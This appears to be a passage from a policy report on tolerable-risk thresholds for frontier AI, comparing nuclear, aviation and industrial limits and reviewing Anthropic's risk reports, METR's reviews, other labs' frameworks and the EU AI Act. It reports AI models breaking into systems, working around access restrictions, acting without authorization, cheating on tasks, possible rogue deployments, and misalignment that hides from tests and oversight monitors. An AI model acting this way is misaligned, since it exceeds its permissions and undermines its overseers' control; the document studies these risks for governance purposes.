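The reactor goal limits how often reactor cores are damaged, which may or may not lead to deaths. A country with 100 reactors that all just met the goal would average one damaged core per century. The workplace limit applies to each worker rather than each machine, and someone who worked for 40 years at the upper limit would have about a 4% chance of being killed by the job. Converting one of these figures into another requires knowing how many machines there are, how long people are exposed to them and how often an accident kills.

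Countries also set different limits for the same hazard. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects such limits, gives $10^{-4}$ a year for core damage in the United States and Japan but $10^{-5}$ in France, Russia, Finland and Canada. The limits differ much more for accidents with 1,000 deaths. For the transport of dangerous substances, the UK Health and Safety Commission treated a yearly chance of $10^{-4}$ as unacceptable and $10^{-6}$ as acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment set the corresponding levels at $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-11}$. The limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, $10^{-7}$ a year for an event of that size, is a tenth of the level the UK commission treated as acceptable but 100 times the level the Swiss office treated as unacceptable.

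Regulators also do not treat these numbers as sufficient. The FAA tells manufacturers that numerical analysis supplements engineering judgment and does not replace it. It also requires them to assume that any single component will fail, however unlikely that is, and to show that the failure would not be catastrophic. The NRC document describes safety goals as general guides that are not meant for specific licensing decisions. The advice to let risk thresholds inform AI decisions without determining them is therefore close to what aviation and nuclear power do, except that those industries also have engineering rules to rely on.

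### Numbers proposed for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in late 2025 that he wanted AI companies to prove they could reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in 100 million. He based the figure on an analogy with nuclear reactors and described it as in line with their requirements, but it is stricter than the national limits above. It is 10,000 times lower than the American goal for core damage, and ten times lower than the French and Russian limits for a large release, which *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* puts at $10^{-7}$ a year. Losing control of AI could kill far more people than a reactor accident, so a stricter limit makes sense, but the analogy does not show how much stricter it should be.

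*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), the main Berkeley study of the question, defines intolerable outcomes mostly by capability. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model crosses the line if it is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals. Raman and colleagues set this line by working back from the outcome they fear and leaving a margin, because testers may miss abilities and users can get around safeguards. For models whose weights anyone can download, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the level of a human expert. They propose no probabilities, but they would like future versions to include likelihoods and offer templates with the percentages left as $x$ and $y$.

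The 2025 survey by Schuett and colleagues, a joint project of GovAI, the OECD and Oxford researchers, did not produce a number either. Asked how risk thresholds should be justified, the experts gave almost equal, mild support to expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about using the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving. They also tended to agree that thresholds from other industries may not suit AI (0.82), which weakens the case for one of the methods they supported.

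The remaining figures, Buhl and colleagues' one in ten million a year and Clymer and colleagues' 0.1% per deployment, are placeholders. A limit needs a stated scope because risk adds up across deployments. If ten developers each deployed one new model a year for ten years, and each deployment had exactly a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5%.

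### How a limit shrinks

A limit for one developer in one year depends on how much harm society will accept in total. Suppose that a catastrophe would kill everyone exposed to it, and that society accepts $B$ expected deaths over $T$ years from $D$ developers with equal shares. If $N$ people are exposed, the yearly limit for each developer is approximately

$$p = \frac{B}{N \times D \times T}.$$

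The figures below use an invented budget of 10 expected deaths.

| People exposed | Developers | Years | Yearly limit for each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 10 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 million | 5 | 10 | 1 in 5 million |
| 1 million | 1 | 50 | 1 in 5 million |
| 8 billion | 1 | 10 | 1 in 8 billion |
| 8 billion | 5 | 50 | 1 in 200 billion |

The budget of 10 deaths is the same in every row, although a society might well allow more deaths over 50 years than over 10. If it allowed 50, the limit in the last row would be one in 40 billion. If more companies enter the market after a regulator has divided the budget, either every existing developer's limit has to fall or the total risk rises.

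The formula also treats one accident with a million deaths as no worse than a million accidents with one death each. Some regulators are more averse to large accidents. Under the Dutch nuclear rule, an accident with 100 times as many deaths must be 10,000 times less likely. If that rule were applied here, going from one million deaths to eight billion would lower the limit by a factor of 64 million instead of 8,000.

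No developer could show that its risk is below one in 200 billion, because the chance that the safety argument is wrong would be far larger than that. This is the best reason for stating the limit as a capability threshold that testers can check. But the threshold would have to be so low that almost no one could imagine how a model at that level could lead to catastrophe, and frontier models may already exceed it.

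### Marginal and absolute risk

Absolute risk is the total chance of a harm. Marginal risk is the amount one developer's system adds to the risk that would exist without it. For harms that were possible before AI, such as cyberattacks, a developer can reasonably be held responsible only for the risk it adds. Choosing a baseline for measuring that added risk is difficult. Ziosi and colleagues found developers using human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models as baselines.

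The choice matters because small additions build up. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.3% and no new model may add more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk at the time of its release. Five developers each release two models a year, and each model adds 0.05 points, half the limit. After three years and 30 releases, the yearly risk has grown to 1.8%. If the same 0.1-point limit had applied to the total increase over the original 0.3%, the third release would have exceeded it.

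This is even harder to notice when a developer reports relative increases. The first release raises the risk by 17% and the thirtieth by only 3%, even though both add the same number of expected attacks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this build-up "risk creep". It also says a fixed historical baseline has the opposite problem, because it could hold back a careful company while less careful ones go ahead. According to the report, in mid-2025 Anthropic compared risk before safeguards with a fixed 2023 baseline, while Meta looked for "net new" outcomes that existing tools, including other companies' frontier models, could not produce.

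If each company counts only the risk its model adds beyond its competitors' models, some risk can go uncounted. Suppose two companies are about to release equally capable models, and either release alone would raise the yearly risk from 0.3% to 0.8%. Each company can correctly calculate that its own model adds nothing, because its rival's release will bring the risk to 0.8% anyway. Yet the two releases together add half a percentage point, and only an agreement between the companies or a regulator can address that increase.

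A similar rule exists in European transport, where a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing ones. It works there partly because a new train usually replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model often adds to the models already in use. Raman and colleagues object most strongly to comparing open-weight models with earlier open-weight models, because companies can withdraw models they host but cannot recall downloaded weights. Each release would then permanently raise the baseline risk against which the next is judged, which they call "a slippery slope".

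Marginal risk is still useful for deciding whether a particular safeguard or delay would help. It cannot show that the total risk is acceptable, so someone has to track the total separately.

### A fixed limit, a balance, or as low as practicable

Supporters of a fixed limit want it set before anyone knows the test results, because a company with a finished model has strong reasons to find the model's risk acceptable. A single limit in deaths or dollars would also hold biological and cyber risks to the same standard, and let developers find the cheapest way to meet it. Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk.

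But a fixed limit also gives companies a reason to underestimate risk. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed were quite worried that companies would play down risks to stay under a threshold (1.44). *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* favors much stricter standards for AI, but not "regulation asking for fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments".

One reason to weigh risks against benefits is that caution can do harm. If an AI system would save 100,000 lives a year through better medicine, a limit that keeps it off the market would result in 100,000 more deaths a year. If we count only expected deaths, in a world of eight billion people, that benefit would outweigh any yearly extinction risk below one in 80,000. Many people would reject that trade. Saving some people does not justify the risk of death to everyone else, and a slower, safer route might bring most of the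 same benefits a few years later.

Measuring the benefits is also hard. Maritime regulators calculated aviation's risk per unit of economic benefit, measured by company revenue, and applied that ratio to ships. Revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery made with AI. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify.

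British regulators use a third approach that limits the role of both numbers and benefits. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which concerns major industrial hazards, divides risk into three regions. Risk in the top region is unacceptable, and risk in the bottom region is broadly acceptable. Risk in the middle region is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means the operator must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

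Suppose a safeguard costs 10 million dollars a year and halves the annual chance of an accident from $10^{-4}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$. If the accident would kill 1,000 people, the safeguard prevents 0.05 expected deaths a year. At an assumed 5 million dollars per death prevented, that is worth 250,000 dollars a year, so the safeguard costs 40 times its benefit and the operator could probably decline it. If the accident would kill a million people, the same safeguard is worth 250 million dollars a year and the operator must install it. For AI catastrophes, the standard would therefore require almost any safeguard that clearly works.

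A weakness of the standard is that it relies on knowing whether a safeguard clearly works. The experts in the survey agreed that it is still unclear which safeguards are adequate for which capabilities (1.13), and a company can't compare cost with benefit if it does not know the benefit. Critics in other industries also find the standard vague and say it can discourage innovation. A more serious problem is that the standard alone could allow a very high risk when no good safeguard exists, because that risk may already be as low as is practicable. The upper limit is meant to prevent this by requiring an operator who cannot get below it to stop.

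The experts preferred this combination to the other options in the survey. They supported an upper limit (1.25), a lower limit (0.91) and a duty to reduce risk between them (0.90), and opposed a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67). The survey questions presupposed thresholds, so the results may overstate the support. The combination still seems the most defensible for AI, because it continues to require improvement after an uncertain estimate falls below the upper limit.

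### Consent on the public's behalf

British limits depend partly on who has accepted the risk. The HSE tolerates ten times as much risk for workers, who know about the hazard and are paid for the job, as for members of the public who have it imposed on them. According to a document on nuclear risk published by the ONR, the British nuclear regulator, regulators also apply different limits to different industries because people accept some hazards more readily than others. By this reasoning, a developer's employees or paying users might accept a risk from its models for themselves, but they could not accept it for other people, who would be most of the victims in a catastrophe.

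Scientists can estimate a risk, but deciding whether to accept it is a different kind of question. Teaching material from the Open University assigns that decision to society as a whole and gives no group a privileged position by right. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, agrees at least in principle. It wrote that the trade-off between risk and benefit requires public discussion and "appropriate governance structures". Until such structures exist, companies set the acceptable level of risk themselves each time they release a model.

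The surveyed experts strongly rejected leaving thresholds to AI companies alone (−1.43) and leaned against leaving them to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). They were less supportive of input from the general public (0.66) than from research institutions (1.43), and some doubted that people without technical knowledge could contribute much. That doubt is reasonable when the task is estimating a model's risk, but it applies less to deciding how much risk to accept, because specialists have no special authority on that question.

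Elected governments have the best existing claim to accept risk on their citizens' behalf. They already do this for reactors and chemical plants, and citizens can vote them out. They can also consult the public, as the UK's Health and Safety Executive did before it settled its approach to tolerable risk, though it received only a little over 150 responses.

No government can consent to a risk on behalf of people in other countries, yet a pandemic or an AI system out of human control would cross borders. Raman and colleagues point out that damage a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic for a poor one, so what counts as "severe" varies by country. An international body would have a better claim to speak for everyone at risk, but its members would first have to agree on a limit, and they still differ by a factor of ten on reactor safety, a much older question.

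## What have AI developers published, and what did reviewers find?

Anthropic has published reports that come close to being safety cases for its models. In each, it argues from evidence to a rating such as "very low" rather than a probability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of the reports. It has mostly agreed with the ratings but found weaknesses in the arguments behind them.

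### From a pilot to a regular report

The series began in October 2025 as a practice run. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, would require an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model passed a certain level of ability in AI research. No model had passed that level, but the company wanted to learn what such a case involves before it had to rely on one. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They called this sabotage risk and rated it "very low, but not completely negligible".

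Bowman and colleagues were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out a complex plan without being detected. Clymer and colleagues call the first kind of argument a trustworthiness argument and the second an inability argument. Bowman and colleagues did not think these two arguments were enough, so they also examined the most plausible routes to sabotage one by one.

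Anthropic (2025) chose not to call its report a safety case, because that might imply it had shown the risk to be below a level fixed in advance, when it was only describing the level of risk it believed existed. It wrote the argument so that it could also apply to later models with similar abilities. Opus 4.1 met the conditions for this, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, so the report did not cover two models that were already on the market when it came out.

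In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a second report of this kind, the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026) judged that this model had not reached the level at which its policy required a report either. But it said that ruling out that a model had reached this level was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It had therefore promised a sabotage report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the policy required one.

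Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. The 2023 version relied on if-then commitments, which required the company to put specified safeguards in place if a model crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing such tests did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results.

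The old policy also committed Anthropic to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. The company now lists the most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and does not promise to follow them if other companies do not. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticized the company for dropping its commitment to slow down or stop when it cannot provide enough assurance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

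Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under the new policy, covered all of the company's models, including those it ran only internally. It rated four kinds of catastrophic risk.

| Risk | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI models sabotage the organizations that use them | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research speeds up technology enough to upset the balance of power, or helps AI with dangerous goals | Very low |
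| Individuals or small groups obtain existing types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups develop new types | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The percentages in the report describe how bad a harm would be. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by, for example, 50% or more. This is a proportional increase, so the absolute increase can't be calculated without a baseline likelihood.

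### What the policy requires

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires a Risk Report every three to six months. For each kind of risk, the company must present its evidence about what the models can do and how they behave, describe its safeguards, and assess the absolute risk that remains. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk and report noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from those described in the previous report.

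The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If they rely heavily on an argument about marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report.

Anthropic's policy doesn't set a maximum probability of catastrophe or call for an estimate of that probability. Anthropic says on its policy page that Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the published ratings are in words rather than numbers.

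The policy requires an outside review only if a model has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are so extensive that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review, but it did not do so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's claim-by-claim commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR's reviews have therefore depended on Anthropic's willingness to invite them.

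Between the February and August reports, Anthropic revised two of its capability thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for new chemical and biological weapons. Some such changes are clarifications. An earlier version, for instance, left it unclear whether "doubling the rate of progress" referred to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. But a threshold does not tightly constrain a company that can redefine it as its models get close. Mowshowitz would rather developers honor a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because commitments exist for such cases.

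### How the August report divides the harm

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of July 15. The two most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system that Anthropic calls Model 2. Employees used Model 2 heavily to write software and generate training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

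The section on misalignment reaches its rating through eight numbered claims. Its definition of misalignment covers computations that nobody can observe. As Mowshowitz quotes it, a computation inside a model is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood the computation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's principles for the model.

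Anthropic wants to estimate the total expected catastrophic harm that such computations would cause despite its safeguards. It first sets aside misalignment that a person or an AI system deliberately engineered. The remaining misalignment could cause harm through eight listed pathways or an unlisted one. The eight pathways broadly cover undermining safety research, tampering with the development of later models, operating outside the company's control, and interfering with other AI developers or governments.

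The risk from the listed pathways, which Anthropic calls covered risk, has three possible sources:

- Known misalignment is any form that Anthropic has reason to think exists.
- Unknown pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, so it ought to show up during training or testing.
- Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only under narrow conditions that testers could plausibly miss.

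For each source $i$, the expected harm is the product of three factors, so

$$R_{\text{covered}} = \sum_i P_i \times H_i \times U_i,$$

where $P_i$ is the probability that this form of misalignment occurs, $H_i$ the expected harm if it does, and $U_i$ the fraction of the harm that safeguards would not prevent. The table shows how Anthropic rates the factors.

| Source | Probability | Expected harm | Prevention by safeguards |
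|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | No separate rating | Low, counting both its probability and its size | Likely |

Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low. For routes not on its list, it argues that its search for threats was sufficient.

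The first of the eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight. The evidence is that they do poorly when tested on reasoning outside their written output, leaving things out of that output, disguising their actions and choosing when to act. If models cannot hide misbehavior, seeing none is good evidence that there is little of it. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

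The factors in the formula are not independent, because underestimating how good the models are at hiding would make both too low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor puts the chance of pervasive misalignment at 0.1% and the share of harm that safeguards would miss at 30%. If the models turned out to be good at hiding, the assessor might raise these figures to 2% and 90%, which would make the product 60 times as high.

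Mowshowitz accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. He also disputes the division between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment, because a model might misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it. That would be among the most dangerous forms of misalignment, yet it would count as context-dependent, the category where testing provides the least reassurance. He rejects the claim that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment, since such misalignment would already have escaped detection. This objection is strong, although a safeguard such as restricted access can limit harm from undetected behavior.

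His other main complaint is that Anthropic's success in dealing with the eight pathways it listed and prepared for is little evidence about threats it did not foresee. Kaplan and Garrick assigned unforeseen scenarios their own probability for this reason, whereas Anthropic has only a verbal argument that its list is good enough.

### What the words leave out

The formula multiplies probabilities, so "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" must first be converted to numbers, and readers may convert them differently. Suppose one reader takes the phrases to mean a 0.1% chance of pervasive misalignment and a 70% chance that safeguards prevent the harm, while another takes them to mean 5% and 55%. The chance of unprevented harm is then 0.03% for the first reader and 2.25% for the second, a 75-fold difference even though both accept the same wording. If that harm were always a catastrophe, the first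 figure would be below the 0.1% limit that Clymer and colleagues used as an example, and the second would be more than 20 times the limit.

Adding verbal ratings has a similar problem. The total risk cannot be lower than any of its parts, so, as Mowshowitz points out, the "low" rating for engineered misalignment makes the overall rating at least "low", even if every other risk is "very low". But the words don't show how much higher the total should be. If "low" means anything up to 1%, three separate risks near the top of that range add up to almost 3%.

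Anthropic could give a range or an upper limit for each factor. Reviewers could then say which figure they disputed and by how much, and anyone could compare the total with a risk threshold. A single precise figure could mislead readers more than a vague word. The cyberattack models described earlier produced ranges in which the top was about 200 times the bottom, and estimates of deceptive behavior in AI would rest on even less data.

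*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies across the industry do not make structured claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Better methods would take research, but companies could state their present judgments more exactly now.

### Why the rating rose

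In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The eight claims, taken at face value, still supported "very low" for covered risk, but the company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents.

These are the incidents described earlier. Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins on July 30, and AISI reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions in a test AISI ran. Anthropic disclosed the fourth break-in on September 9, after the August report came out.

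Anthropic's explanations changed over time. According to criticism by Calvin that Mowshowitz relays, the company wrote in a letter to Congress, which it later walked back, that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In September Anthropic judged the behavior in the four break-ins misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

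The August argument rests partly on the claims that a model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe and that Anthropic would catch at least one. The four break-ins weaken the second claim. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic found the first three only through a large search of old transcripts, which it began after an incident at OpenAI. If monitoring has an independent 20% chance of catching each attempt, the chance of catching at least one of 20 is about 99%, but it is zero if nobody checks the place where the attempts occur. The break-ins do not contradict the claim that models lack strong covert capabilities, since the models made no effort to hide what they were doing.

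The fourth dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model at the center of the February report. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. When the company rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible" in February, it already had a record of this model breaking into someone else's system but did not know it. The February rating could still be right, because a reckless break-in during a test is far from a catastrophe. But the incident shows that a developer may have seen no such behavior only because it hasn't looked in the right place.

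Anthropic also raised its rating for existing types of chemical and biological weapon. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, says the company had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Those filters were among the main safeguards behind the February rating. So in two of the four categories, the company raised its assessment within six months after learning that it had been wrong about something it relied on. Two cases are too few for a statistic, but they fit the earlier point that doubt about a safety argument can outweigh the risk the argument describes. Anthropic also deserves credit for publishing these failures, which outsiders would probably not have discovered.

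The August rating for misalignment has a narrower scope than the February one. In February, Anthropic's definition of sabotage included inadvertent harm by a model, and the report mentioned innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The August definition excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. The rating rose despite the narrower scope, so Anthropic's view may have changed by more than the one-step increase suggests. Mowshowitz thinks narrowing the scope was a mistake, because much of the damage in the OpenAI incident, which ended in a break-in at the model-hosting site Hugging Face, was incidental to what the AI was trying to do.

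In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases, including some in which models had worked around access restrictions or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reported minimal real-world impact and considered the behavior much less severe than the break-ins.

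### What METR found

METR endorsed the 2025 pilot report's overall rating in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its reviewers had redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other non-public material. Anthropic's internal stress-testing team reached the same verdict in a separate review. Both teams doubted some of the report's arguments and evidence, and Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with their criticisms.

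METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 in March and found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. It again accepted that the risk was low. But the model's ability to recognize tests might have weakened the assessment of its behavior, and some misaligned behavior might have gone undetected. The January break-in by an early version of the same model turned out to be one such case, which neither METR nor Anthropic knew about at the time.

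METR's review of the section on automated research in the February Risk Report was more critical. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" risk rating. Anthropic had argued that because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, it could not automate research and development, and so the risk from such automation was very low.

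The evidence for the first step was the weak point. The model had reached the top of most tests of autonomous work, so these could no longer measure its limits. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members. Even if the 16 were a random sample and had all given the same answer, up to about 17% of the wider staff could disagree at the usual 95% confidence level. A larger survey would narrow that range, but it would still measure opinions about the model, not its ability. Anthropic planned changes to the public report in response.

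METR reviewed two sections of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz summarizes the result as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. This agreement provides limited assurance, since reviewers who work only from a company's own report can test its reasoning but not whether its account is complete. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions.

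METR had much more access for the section on automated research, including to a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. Under Anthropic's policy, AI research counts as automated if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. The doubling applies to the rate of compound growth, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81.

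In August Anthropic judged that this had not happened, but it was less confident than before. Mowshowitz cites a test of how well models could replace Anthropic's researchers, on which Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such disagreements matter because crossing the policy's threshold for automated AI research is one of the two conditions that make outside review compulsory.

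METR also assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. The report covers mid-February to mid-March and concerns rogue deployments, in which AI agents run without the company's permission or control. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-generated summary, METR analyzed 44 incidents of misaligned behavior and concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment. METR also concluded that they could not have made one that would withstand serious efforts to shut it down.

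This finding is compatible with Anthropic's "very low but not negligible" risk for the same period, because a small rogue deployment that staff soon shut down would not be a catastrophe. But the finding is reassuring mainly because the agents had limited abilities, which grow as models improve. The summary also reports that monitors caught more than 80% of attempts in artificial scenarios, and that 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. The report does not cover the whole risk, because METR left out indirect ways in which AI might undermine human control.

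### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within months of its first policy in 2023. Both companies organize theirs around capability thresholds. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches "High" capability in any of them, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. If the model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI also needs such safeguards during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and OpenAI publishes test results and descriptions of safeguards in a system card when it launches a model.

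OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic is less specific, using "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and declining to define it numerically. However, OpenAI does not say how improbable severe harm must be for a safeguard to be sufficient, so it specifies the severity part of a risk threshold but not the probability.

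Google DeepMind uses the term "safety case", which Anthropic avoided in its pilot. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a "critical capability level", a level at which, without safeguards, the model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For models with advanced abilities in AI research, it also does this before large-scale internal use. The framework does not commit the company to publishing these safety cases. The company mainly publishes model cards and reports of how a model performed in tests against the capability levels.

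Developers publish a system card or model card with the model it describes. Anthropic does this too, but it publishes its Risk Reports on a separate schedule, so they can lag behind its latest models. The Risk Reports cover more, however. The August report shows how Anthropic gets from evidence about models and safeguards to a judgment of the risk that remains across the company, so readers can dispute particular steps, as METR and Mowshowitz have done. With only a list of test results and safeguards, readers would have to work out most of that reasoning themselves.

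None of the three companies states a numerical probability that its models will cause a catastrophe. They do address the other two parts of Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk, describing the scenarios in some detail and sometimes putting figures on the damage.

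## What do laws and public commitments require?

None of the main European and American rules for frontier AI requires a developer to give a numerical probability of catastrophe. The European rules come closest, because developers must estimate how likely each serious harm is, but the estimate can be in words. In most cases the developer also decides how much risk is acceptable, and the law mainly requires it to write down that decision and act on it. The table compares seven laws, commitments and proposals.

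| | Must the developer state a probability? | Who sets the limit? | Who checks the estimate? | What follows if the risk is too high? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, but words are enough | The developer | Outside evaluators test the model, and the EU's AI Office can investigate | The developer must reduce the risk before proceeding |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | No | The developer | Nobody, unless the developer invites them | The developer has promised not to develop or deploy the model |
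| California's SB 53 | No | The developer | Nobody routinely | The developer must do what its own framework says |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | The developer | A new state office oversees developers | Much the same as in California |
| US executive order (June 2026) | No published requirement | The government, case by case | The government, through early access | Officially nothing, but the government has forced a withdrawal by other means |
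| White House Accord (September 2026) | No announced requirement | Not announced | Auditors hired by the company | No announced penalty |
| Amodei's proposal (November 2026) | Depends on the final law | Depends on the final law | Outside testers, and evaluators inside the company | The government could block training |

### Legal tiers in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sorts systems into risk tiers. These tiers are legal categories, and nobody computes a probability to place a system in one. The Act bans some practices outright, such as harmful manipulation. It puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, requires chatbots to tell users that they are not human, and leaves most other systems alone.

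A system is high-risk if its purpose is on a list in the Act or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk because recruitment is on the list, whether it wrongly rejects 1% of good candidates or 20%. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and lawmakers presumably considered both when they drew up the list. But a company can classify a system by reading the list, which is simpler than estimating a probability and harder to manipulate.

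The duties for systems on the list were due to start in August 2026. An amendment moved them to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products will start on August 2, 2028, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains.

General-purpose models have separate rules. The label "systemic risk" normally depends on the compute threshold described earlier, so it is not based on a risk estimate either. The experts who led the drafting of the safety rules for models with this label assumed that the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it.

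### What the Code of Practice asks for

Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to comply. It is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show compliance in some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

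The Code's safety rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A developer first identifies the risks from its model, which must include loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. It writes scenarios for each risk and then carries out "risk modelling", which the Code defines as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. This definition does not mention probabilities, so a well-argued description of each pathway might be enough, whereas SaferAI's risk models also attach a number to every step.

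The developer must then estimate the probability and severity of harm. The Code accepts a single score such as "moderate" or Anthropic's "low", a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high", or ranges of percentages and euros. For example, a yearly probability of 1% to 3% and damage of 1 billion to 10 billion euros imply expected damage of 10 million to 300 million euros a year. A regulator could compare that range with other risks, but couldn't calculate one from "unlikely" and "high".

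Both the modelling and the estimation must use methods that are at least "state of the art". Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not specify which methods qualify and that specialists have not agreed on any. As quantitative methods improve, the regulator could argue that a one-word score is no longer state of the art. A developer could reply that the Code gives such a score as an example.

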